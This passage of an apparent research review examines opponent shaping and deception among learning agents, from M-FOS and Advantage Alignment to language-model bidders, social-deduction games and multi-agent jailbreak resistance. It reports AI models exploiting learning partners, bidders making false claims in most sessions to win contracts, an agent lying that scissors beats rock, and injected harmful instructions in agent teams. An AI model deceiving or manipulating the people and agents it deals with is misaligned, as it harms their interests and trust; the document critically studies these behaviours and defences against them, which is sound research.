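*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed these limits with a method called M-FOS, which places one game inside another. In each move of the outer game, the shaping agent chooses a strategy for a whole episode of the inner game. The other agent learns from that episode and starts the next one with a changed strategy. The shaping agent's score is its total over 100 such episodes. An ordinary learning algorithm can then find the choices that score best without being told how the other agent learns, because that learning is part of how the environment responds.

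The table shows average payoffs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

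Against M-FOS, the naive learner earned less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. A fixed extortion strategy can't push a target below that guaranteed payoff. M-FOS played tit for tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between outright defection and something close to extortion. The learner adjusted too slowly to reach its best response before M-FOS changed again.

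Foerster and colleagues hoped that LOLA would end the arms race. A more advanced version that anticipated a LOLA opponent scored −1.17 against LOLA, worse than the −1.04 that LOLA scored against itself. But they warned that a wider search for strategies might find a way to exploit LOLA, and M-FOS did. Its success depended on the search method Lu and colleagues used. M-FOS scored −0.73 against LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best of many candidates, but with a standard gradient-based method it scored −1.03 and LOLA scored −1.02. A learner that has withstood one kind of attacker may therefore be easy for another to exploit.

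In more complex games, M-FOS needs two connected agents, one to play and one to guide it. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with a single agent, SHAPER, whose memory lasts from one episode to the next. The paper distinguishes history, meaning what has happened in the current episode, from context, meaning how the other agent has changed over several episodes. An agent needs history to return a defection and context to infer how its partner learns, such as how quickly it adapts or what it is trying to achieve.

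### Shaping a language model

Language models can be shaped in the same way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted these methods into an algorithm called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, an open Google model much smaller than those companies now deploy as agents. In each round, each player received a description of the game and replied with a single token for its move.

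Each trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The naive learner saw only the previous round's moves and updated after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of each outcome in the trial and updated only after all five episodes, so it could see the effects of the learner's updates before making its own.

The difference in timing matters because it changes which payoffs each player considers. Suppose that, as in this experiment, mutual cooperation earns 3 per round, exploiting a cooperator earns 4 and mutual defection earns 1. The other player starts by cooperating but switches to permanent defection after an episode in which it is exploited. Defecting earns 80 points in the first episode and cooperating earns 60, so an agent that updates after each episode learns to defect. Over the whole five-episode trial, however, defecting earns 80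 + 4 × 20 = 160 points and cooperating earns 300. An agent that updates after the trial can learn that it is worth giving up 20 points in the first episode.

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of players on five games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** the payoffs are those above, and a cooperator who is exploited earns 0.
- **Matching pennies:** one player wins 1 from the other if their choices match, and loses 1 if they differ.
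- **Chicken:** both players earn 2 if they swerve and −5 if they both go straight. If only one swerves, it earns 1 and the other earns 3.
- **Stag hunt:** two players who hunt stag earn 4 each, but a lone stag hunter earns nothing. Hunting hare earns 3 if the other player hunts stag and 1 if not.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus:** the shaper earns 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation.

After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows their average payoffs per round.

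| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners always ended up defecting against each other. The shaper got the learner to cooperate almost all the time while the shaper itself defected. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. It earned at least 3.95 whether the learner initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time.

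The extra information alone doesn't explain these results. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode, the Prisoner's Dilemma still ended in mutual defection. But in that game, the shaper's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, was also a tenth of the learner's. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the Red King effect, which could not have appeared in the control experiment because both players had the same rate. Slowness can't explain the result in matching pennies, where the shaper had the higher learning rate.

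Some of the exploitation also depended on how the learner was trained. The learner could have guaranteed itself 1 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma by defecting, and an average of 0 in matching pennies by tossing a coin. A learner with vanishing regret would do at least this well in the long run. In Chicken, a player can guarantee itself only 1 and the learner got 1.01, so vanishing regret would not have helped it, just as it doesn't help a firm whose rival always insists on the larger share of a contract.

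### Why a learner shouldn't block all influence

If a learner that blocked every attempt at shaping then earned what two naive learners earn together, it would earn 0.90 more per round than a shaped learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but 2.66 less in the stag hunt. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners in the stag hunt settled on hunting hare, because neither would risk hunting stag alone. The shaper was rewarded only for its own payoff, but it could raise that payoff only by getting the learner to hunt stag too.

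The combined payoff is a poor guide to whether shaping has harmed the learner. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, it rose from 2.00 to 4.06, although the learner's share fell to almost nothing. A better rule might be to accept influence unless the learner's average payoff falls below what it can guarantee itself. This would limit its losses in the Prisoner's Dilemma and matching pennies without ruling out cooperation in the stag hunt. But it would not protect the learner in Chicken, and a learner that applied it too strictly would stop hunting stag after its first failed hunt. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test this or any other defence.

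Rewarding the shaper for the learner's payoff as well as its own may not be enough to produce mutual cooperation either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus, the shaper had nothing to gain by defecting on a cooperator, and both players did better. Garcia Segura and colleagues also rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but it then cooperated while the learner defected.

LOLA's update rule gives another reason to be open to influence. If the other agent can't learn, *η* is 0 and the extra term vanishes. In the earlier example, agent 1 then has no reason to return cooperation and gradually stops cooperating. Agents that can't be influenced may therefore receive less cooperation from others. In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, a naive learner earned −1.54 against LOLA but −1.99 against another naive learner.

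A learner can gain more than the agent shaping it. Khan and colleagues tested a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents move around a grid and collect items that determine whether they cooperate or defect. Two naive learners earned about 5.6 each per episode. When one agent used SHAPER, it earned 22.4 and the learner earned 21.5. When it used a version of M-FOS instead, it earned 15.5 and the learner earned 23.9. But in the Coin Game, the agent using SHAPER earned 4.6 while the learner lost 3.4, so being shapeable can leave the same learner much better or much worse off, depending on the game.

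### When both agents shape

Two LOLA agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma but score very badly in Chicken. In the version of Chicken that Lu and colleagues used, each player loses 100 in a crash. The agents averaged −85.96, so they must have crashed in about 86 per cent of rounds.

Each agent expects the other to adapt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it rewards cooperation so that the other will learn to cooperate, and when both agents do this, they cooperate. In Chicken, it goes straight so that the other will learn to swerve, and when both do this, they crash. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) similarly attributes LOLA's failures to agents pressing ahead because they expect their opponents to comply.

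Two M-FOS agents avoided this, averaging −0.01 each in Chicken. Lu and colleagues first trained them only against naive learners, then gradually paired them with each other more often. Without such a schedule, the outcome can depend heavily on where the agents start.

Moving first also helps. LOLA tends to go straight after a single update, so it averaged 0.87 against an M-FOS agent that had to start from a random strategy, while M-FOS averaged −0.94. When M-FOS could choose its starting strategy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5. An agent may therefore need to commit to going straight before its opponent does, which is dangerous if both try.

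### Advantage Alignment

A safer shaper would help a partner that treats it well and stop helping one that doesn't. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced a way to learn this without calculating the other agent's next update. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average result in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time *t*, *A*₁(*t*), with

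*A*₁(*t*) + *βγ* × *S* × *A*₂(*t*).

Here *A*₂(*t*) is the other agent's advantage, *β* sets the strength of the effect, and *γ* is a discount factor. *S* is the sum of agent 1's own earlier advantages, with recent ones counting more.

For example, suppose an action leaves agent 1 worse off by 1 and the other agent better off by 3, and that *β* and *γ* are both 1. If things have been going well for agent 1, so *S* is 2, the total is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and agent 1 learns to take the action more often. If *S* is −2, the total is −7 and it learns to avoid the action. This produces a kind of reciprocity, similar to tit for tat, that also works in games where no single move counts as cooperation.

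Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, extended the formula to larger groups by adding a term for every other agent. They used it in a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, where it produced more total wealth than standard reinforcement learning. However, they first had to make spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because the original setting created little conflict between private and collective interests.

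In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied Advantage Alignment to the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one of their games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player is dealt a rock, paper, scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Players see only their own hands, and each sends a message before proposing how many coins to take. Together they do best by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each player an average of 50 points per round.

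The table shows average points per round. Greedy agents learned from their own rewards, and unconditional cooperators from the sum of both players' rewards.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
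| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment agents cooperated somewhat less than the unconditional cooperators, but lost much less to greedy agents. They also exploited the cooperators to some extent.

Piche and colleagues then froze several models and trained new agents to earn as much as possible against them. One new agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Agents trained against the frozen Advantage Alignment models learned to cooperate instead.

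This is good evidence that the trained strategy is hard to exploit, but it doesn't show that the learning process is hard to steer, because a frozen model isn't learning. The attackers were also ordinary reinforcement learners, not shapers such as M-FOS. GPT-OSS-120B had no training on the game, so some of the difference may come from practice rather than from Advantage Alignment. Training was unreliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, failed. During training, each agent also needs to know how well the other is doing, which a competitor might not reveal.

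### Noticing a manipulator that one can't model

In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Nitay Alon and colleagues designed anomaly detection for an agent whose opponent is too sophisticated for it to model. The agent checks whether the opponent behaves like any of the types it knows, and changes its policy if none fits.

One test used 12 rounds of the ultimatum game, in which a sender offers a receiver a share of 1 unit, in steps of a tenth. The receiver knows of two kinds of sender. One starts with low offers and raises them after a refusal, up to a limit. The other makes random offers. The receiver should refuse low offers from the first kind to get higher ones later, but accept any offer from a random sender, because refusing doesn't affect its later offers.

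A more sophisticated sender can predict this reasoning and exploit it. It opens with a fairly high offer, which convinces the receiver that it is random, and then offers very little. The receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of offers. Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise beliefs from evidence, therefore leads the receiver to believe wrongly that the sender is random.

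The total of the sender's offers distinguishes it from a random sender. Suppose it offers 0.5 once and then 0.1 eleven times, for a total of 1.6. A random sender's offers would total 6 on average, and would total 1.6 or less in only about one in 100,000 games.

The defence uses two checks of this kind. The first tests whether the pattern of offers is typical. For opponents whose moves depend on what has happened before, the receiver simulates many sequences and compresses them with gzip, a common file-compression program. A sequence that repeats itself too much compresses unusually well. The second check compares the receiver's total payoff with the range expected from each type of sender. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game.

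Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it refuses all further offers. Refusing hurts both players, but a sender that can predict the refusal has a reason to avoid triggering it. In a game of pure conflict, the receiver would instead switch to the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff.

The defence narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and keep their total within the expected range. Senders that valued an agreement only if they kept more than half the money usually stopped making acceptable offers. The threat of refusal works because the sender can foresee it, so a cruder manipulator might trigger a refusal and leave both sides with nothing.

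The receiver can also mistake a random sender for a manipulator. Alon and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each of 25 combinations of settings for the two checks. Stricter settings constrained a manipulator more, but they reduced the receiver's earnings from random senders because it stopped accepting good offers. The receiver can use its models of known senders to limit false alarms, but it can't measure how many manipulators it would miss, because it has no model of manipulators.

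Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If an honest sender had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing each round, it would have a 46 per cent chance of failing at least once in 12 rounds. The true figure would be lower, because each check uses much of the same evidence as the one before. But a single failure leads to permanent refusal, so a false alarm in the third round forfeits nine rounds of offers worth an average of 0.5 each. A temporary refusal would do less damage, but it would also deter manipulators less.

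## Do deception and resistance evolve in populations of artificial agents?

In most experiments on shaping, researchers gave one agent a method for steering the other or for defending itself. Deception and resistance can also arise without anyone building them in, if agents that deceive or resist do better and leave more copies of themselves. Researchers studied this first with evolved robots and self-copying programs, and more recently with language models.

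### Evolved robots and digital parasites

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) evolved simulated robots that competed for food. Each group of ten shared an arena with a food source and a poison source, which looked alike from a distance. Robots scored points for time spent near the food and lost points for time spent near the poison. They could flash a blue light that the others could see. The highest-scoring 20 per cent supplied the genes for each new generation, with mutation and recombination, for 500 generations.

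The first robots flashed blue light at random, about half the time. As they got better at finding the food and staying there, more of the light came from near the food, and robots evolved to approach it. This harmed the robots already feeding, because only eight could fit around the food at once. Selection then favoured robots that stayed dark near food, and by the end they flashed there only about 13 per cent of the time.

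Blue light was now a worse guide to food, and robots became less attracted to it. In a control experiment where robots had to flash at random, attraction kept rising. For a while there was an arms race, because following the light favoured hiding, and hiding favoured following it less. It died down because once few robots followed the light, flashing near food drew few competitors, so selection for hiding weakened before all the robots had stopped flashing there. At the end, 62 per cent of robots never flashed near food, while 11 per cent did so more than half the time.

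*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) describes a longer contest between digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Hosts get the resources they need by performing logic functions, such as AND or OR. A parasite can infect any host that performs one of the same functions, and it takes 80 per cent of the host's computing time. A host can escape by switching to a function that the parasites can't yet perform.

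All the populations started with one of the two simplest functions. The most complex of the nine functions evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them, although hosts gained no extra resources by performing it. Parasites often evolved to perform four or five functions each, including ones that most hosts had abandoned, so hosts couldn't escape just by switching back. Hosts also evolved to change more easily. Mutations that swap one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites.

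Zaman and colleagues reject an arms race as a sufficient explanation, but by "arms race" they mean steady escalation. The rules don't require escalation, because a complex function protects a host no better than a simple one if the parasite can perform both. The contest is an arms race by Dawkins and Krebs's broader account, which allows for cycling, because each side kept adapting to the other. But these parasites steal resources without changing what their hosts do, so the hosts evolved resistance to theft rather than to manipulation.

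### One round of revision in a bidding market

Language-model agents can change much faster than evolved programs, because they can read the record of a contest and rewrite their own instructions. Ying and colleagues tested what happens when they do this to win contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two bidders received a client's request, and each had a private profile of its true costs, skills and schedule. In one scenario, neither bidder could honestly promise what the client wanted, which was an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One could meet the budget but needed 21 days, and the other could finish in 10 days but needed $6,500.

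GPT-4o played the client in every session. It saw what the bidders said but not their profiles, and it was instructed to consider whether each bidder had promised to meet the requirements, which one offered better value and which sounded trustworthy. Another copy of GPT-4o compared the bids with the profiles and counted false claims. Bidders had one chance to review a session and rewrite their strategy. The table shows the results before and after this revision for bidders without explicit permission to deceive.

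| Model | Win rate | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |

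The bidders were already making false claims in at least 84 per cent of sessions before the revision, so deception did not emerge from it. The average number of false claims per session rose from 3.3 to 3.7, while the win rate rose from 6 to 37 per cent. Such a small increase in false claims can hardly explain such a large rise in wins. The bidders may have learned to lie more convincingly, as Ying and colleagues suggest, or they may just have learned to write better bids.

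Some of the rise may come from a change in test format rather than from the revision. The "before" figures are identical to those from a separate test in which each bidder made a single pitch. In that test, the two bidders' win rates added up to at most 16 per cent for any model, so the client seems to have turned both down most of the time. When bidders debated over several rounds, one of them always won. If the revised bidders competed in debates, the new format alone would have raised the average win rate.

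### Was deception stable?

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment had no population in which honest bidders could spread or die out. Each bidder revised its strategy only once, so the results show the direction of that revision but not where a longer process would end.

An even bigger problem for the claim is that the client never learned from a bad choice. If nearly every bidder promises to finish in 14 days, the client learns almost nothing from the promise. Noble's model predicts that receivers will then stop responding to it, and in the Deceiver's Game, investigators do best when most agents are deceivers. Honesty might have become profitable again if the client could have called past customers or withheld payment for late work. Since only the bidders adapted, the experiment was not an arms race either.

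The study shows that competition can push language models further towards deception when nobody checks their claims. People might not have chosen better than GPT-4o, which played the client, under those conditions. Two human experts read 50 of the sessions, and GPT-4o's choices matched theirs 96 per cent of the time.

### Do lies transfer better than honest strategies?

Ying and colleagues also argue that deception spreads because deceptive strategies work in more situations than honest ones. They tested this with three models in ten scenarios. Bidders revised their strategy in one scenario, with advice either to deceive or not to lie, and then competed in the other nine. Bidders that had not revised their strategy won 11 to 22 per cent of the time. Gemini and Qwen won every new contract after advice to deceive, while Qwen won 67 per cent after advice not to lie.

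The proposed explanation is that deception is a more general skill than honesty. A bidder that has learned to promise whatever the client asks for can do so whether the job is building a website or planning a wedding. An honest bidder has to find something it does well that this particular client also wants.

This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Qwen's lower win rate means it lost three of the nine contracts. The supposedly honest bidders were still allowed to misrepresent themselves, and they did. After being advised not to lie, Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders that revised without advice. Ying and colleagues interpret this as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but their measure counts false claims, so the experiment compares two styles of deception.

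All the new scenarios also used the same client model with the same instructions, so the test shows that deception transfers to new jobs but not whether it transfers to new victims. Varying what the clients believed or checked would make the test harder.

### When deception doesn't help

Deception is harder when listeners can confer and vote. In the game *Among Us*, crewmates try to complete tasks while one or more secret impostors kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version in groups of four to eight, with Meta's Llama 3.2 playing every role.

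Gemini classified the deceptive statements by type. Of these, 91.2 per cent were equivocations, such as a player saying they had been near a room but hadn't really seen what happened, and only 2.2 per cent were outright falsehoods. None of the types predicted who won. Impostors won more often than crewmates overall, but the outcome depended on how many impostors there were and whether the crew ejected anyone.

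Agents equivocated more in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger attribute to social pressure. But every ejection follows a meeting, which gives agents more chances to speak, so games with more meetings would contain more equivocation even if pressure had no effect. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates' statements, which suggests that some of it is the model's usual phrasing.

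The contrast with the bidding experiment has several possible causes. Llama 3.2 is an older model than any of the bidders. The two studies also measured different things, since an auditor that compares claims with a private profile will probably miss most vague statements. Bidders could win only by talking, whereas impostors could also win by killing. In any case, agents carried nothing over from one game to the next, so neither deception nor resistance could evolve.

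### Agents that read each other's programs

Deception should also be harder if the target can inspect the deceiver's strategy before play begins. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents based on Kimi K2 write short programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. The agents rewrote their programs up to ten times and could read the opponent's previous program before each rewrite. The programs could also read each other's code during play.

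One group of agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, a second, cooperative group to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive agents often wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead whoever reads them. The cooperative agents wrote the most countermeasures. The deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents in either game.

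Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate how a mixed population would change under replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

A population of cooperative agents and a population of deceivers can both be stable if each type earns more against its own kind than the other type does. For example, suppose cooperative agents earn 3 against each other and 2 against deceivers, while deceivers earn 2.5 against cooperative agents and 2.6 against each other. Cooperative agents then earn more on average and take over if they start as more than about 55 per cent of the population, and otherwise deceivers do. So even if deception were stable in the bidding market, honesty might be stable there too.

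The calculation treats each type's payoffs as fixed and introduces no new types, so an arms race can't occur in the modelled population. The matches between pairs of agents come closer to one. GPT-4o classified the programs and judged only about 10 per cent of the later ones to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. A match was a small arms race when a deceptive agent tried to exploit its opponent, the opponent wrote a countermeasure, and the deceiver then tried to get around it. Whether this led to escalation depended on the game. Programs grew more complex in the Coin Game but simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents settled on variants of tit for tat.

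Reading code is a realistic defence only if agents can understand what they read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models 239 programs that people had written for the Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model, was right 84 per cent of the time even when all the names in the code were scrambled. However, a deceiver could also disguise the logic, which this test left unchanged. Most agents also don't let their opponents see how they will decide.

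### Does detection keep pace?

*WOLF* (2025), a test of language models based on the game Werewolf, starts from the hypothesis that deception improves faster than detection as models develop. A proper test of this would pit successive generations of deceivers against successive generations of detectors. Two studies from 2026 each tested half of the problem.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used the same detector to compare AI deceivers with human ones. In the game Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia, and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. GPT-4o agents played 35 games, each with two mafia members among ten players. GPT-4-Turbo then read each transcript, with the players' roles removed, and named two suspects. It did the same for 28 games between people. The table shows how often at least one suspect was in the mafia.

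| Transcript up to | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% |

Random guessing would succeed 38 per cent of the time in the AI games and 40 per cent in the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people, but the overall gap is only 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 even if the transcripts are treated as independent. They aren't, because each game supplied two to four of them. The gap also reverses on the fourth day, though very few games lasted that long.

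The AI players also wrote about 110 words per message, while the people wrote 6. A detector has to tell the mafia from everyone else, so it can fail because the mafia lie skilfully or because honest players sound suspicious. The GPT-4o agents may all have sounded alike whatever their role. Both models were old by 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current deceivers or detectors.

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead improved the detector and kept the deceivers the same. They used a simplified version of the game Avalon, in which two of the five players are secretly evil and can sabotage the group's missions. One of the good players, the investigator, has to identify the evil pair from the votes, the missions and what the others say. They scripted the events of 250 games and had language models write nearly all the dialogue, using 37 tactics that included half-truths,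 false accusations and honest mistakes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25.

| Detector | Games in which it named exactly the evil pair |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 4 of 25 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 12 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 |
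| Best trained version of Qwen3-8B | 18 of 25 |

A small model can therefore learn to match a much larger one at detecting this kind of deception. Saad and colleagues trained the best version only once, but a similar one averaged 16 of 25 over three training runs.

The results were less clear for deception by people. In 20 games between human players, the best version of the model identified both evil players and no one else in 7 games, compared with 4 before training. But the untrained model had done so in 8 games when Saad and colleagues worded the task differently. Training did improve the model's round-by-round guesses, mainly because the trained model identified more of the evil players. Some of what it learned may have been specific to how language models write deceptive dialogue.

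A detector can also ask the suspected deceiver about its own statements. When Ying and colleagues asked their bidders to do this kind of self-assessment, bidders that had revised without advice, or with advice not to lie, identified all of their deception. After revising with advice to deceive, Gemini and Qwen missed about a third of their deception, often because they classed it as legitimate tactics. A deceiver's adaptation can thus defeat a detector that relies on the deceiver's own account, even if the deceiver isn't trying to fool the detector.

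None of the deceivers that Kao and Saad and their colleagues tested adapted to the detector. A deceiver that could train against Saad and colleagues' best model might find tactics the model misses, and the model might then learn to catch them. Results against fixed deceivers can't show how such a contest would go, so they neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis in *WOLF*.

### Training both sides together

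In the combat game in Hill (2025), *Co-Evolving Complexity*, attackers and defenders did learn at the same time. The attacker designs units and sends them down a board with ten lanes, while four defenders move from side to side and shoot. The attacker can flank the defenders by sending units down both edges at once, or send units one behind another in the same lane so that a tough one shields a more dangerous one. The defenders can spread out or concentrate their fire on one lane.

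Hill trained the two sides together for 500 games, then repeated this 100 times. In a separate experiment, one side learned while its opponent acted at random. The table shows the share of games in which each tactic appeared.

| Tactic | Both sides learn | Opponent acts at random | Both act at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker flanks | 94% | 14% | 10% |
| Attacker sends units in line | 98% | 21% | 7% |
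| Defenders spread out | 93% | 13% | 0.8% |
| Defenders concentrate fire | 81% | 9% | 0.5% |

Hill concludes that strategy stops developing when one side stops adapting. But the random opponents never learned, so they were weak as well as unchanging, and learners did not need clever tactics to beat them. Defenders survived for an average of 216 steps against a random attacker, compared with 19 when both sides acted at random, so they had clearly learned a lot without using the tactics that Hill counted.

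A better test pits a learner against a skilled opponent that no longer changes. Zaman and colleagues did this with their digital parasites. They took the parasites from halfway through each run, when they had already evolved a wide range of functions, and kept that mixture constant while new hosts evolved against it. These hosts evolved more complex functions than hosts without parasites, but less complex ones than hosts whose parasites kept evolving.

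To test whether parasites that change without adapting to their hosts have the same effect as coevolving ones, Zaman and colleagues also replayed the recorded changes in each parasite population to new hosts, which the parasites could no longer respond to. The hosts again evolved less complex functions than under full coevolution. They drove the parasites extinct in 30 of the replays, compared with 12 of the original 50 runs. The loss of the parasites may explain some of the shortfall, but it was also a result of their inability to adapt. If the same holds for language models, a detector trained on a fixed collection of lies will learn something useful, but less than it would from deceivers that respond to it.

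Hill's contest fits the definition of an arms race, since each side's tactics made different tactics worthwhile for the other. But Hill's graph of the defenders' success rising and falling is an illustration, not a plot of a real run, so the evidence for repeated adaptation comes mainly from the final tactics. The attackers also win by force, and don't have to change what the defenders believe or how they learn.

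Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-MARL*, applied the same idea to manipulation among language models. Each team had one agent to analyse a problem, a second to solve it and a third to check the answer. During training, a randomly chosen agent began passing harmful or misleading instructions to the others. The team earned a reward if its final answer was safe, and a smaller one if it was also correct. Meanwhile, a program evolved the attacks by mutating and recombining them and keeping the variants that fooled the team most often.

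The table shows how often attacks from three standard collections succeeded against teams built from models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters.

| Collection of attacks | 1.5 billion, before → after | 3 billion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69% → 48% | 76% → 68% |
| JailBreakV | 23% → 17% | 52% → 46% |
| MultiJail | 17% → 13% | 43% → 36% |

Every kind of attack succeeded less often after training, although many still worked. Larger models were not reliably safer. On MultiJail, attacks succeeded 44 per cent of the time against an untrained team of 7-billion-parameter models and 17 per cent against an untrained team of 1.5-billion-parameter models. The trained teams solved 3 to 5 more of 100 mathematics problems than before training, which could be due to chance.

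This is designed as an arms race over manipulation, in which attacks that beat the current team survive and the team then learns to resist them. But Pan and colleagues measured only the teams' resistance to fixed collections of attacks. They did not report whether the evolving attacks became more effective during training, or how well a team would do after training against attacks that never changed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the arms race and how much from practice at resisting attacks of any kind.

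## What does resistance cost in cooperation?

An agent that ignores everything others tell it is very hard to deceive, but it also can't take advice, heed a warning or accept a good offer. An agent that resists more selectively has the same problems to a lesser degree. For example, a client that has learned to distrust bidders may reject a true promise, spend an afternoon calling an honest firm's past customers, or give up on contractors altogether.

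### Measuring the three costs

Rejected honest messages are easiest to count in an experiment, where the researcher knows which messages are true. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, challenged the answers of seven language models, using the same kinds of pressure whether the model was right or wrong. If *H* is the share of valid corrections a model accepts, it rejects 1 − *H* of them. But a model can keep that figure low by agreeing with everyone, so Basta and colleagues also record *F*, the share of false corrections it accepts, and combine the two in a measure of sensitivity:

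*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for 50 per cent, about 0.84 for 80 per cent and −0.84 for 20 per cent. A model that accepts 80 per cent of valid corrections and 20 per cent of false ones has a *d*′ of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. A more resistant model that accepts 20 per cent of valid corrections and 2 per cent of false ones has a *d*′ of −0.84 − (−2.05) = 1.21. It accepts a tenth as many false corrections, but it rejects four times as many valid ones and is worse at telling the two apart.

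Checking partners takes time, money or computing, and the total is the number of checks multiplied by what each one uses. The loss from refusing partners is harder to measure. A refusal is a loss only if the partner would have behaved well, and a client doesn't find out how well a rejected bidder would have worked. The client could estimate this by hiring a few rejected bidders at random and seeing how they do.

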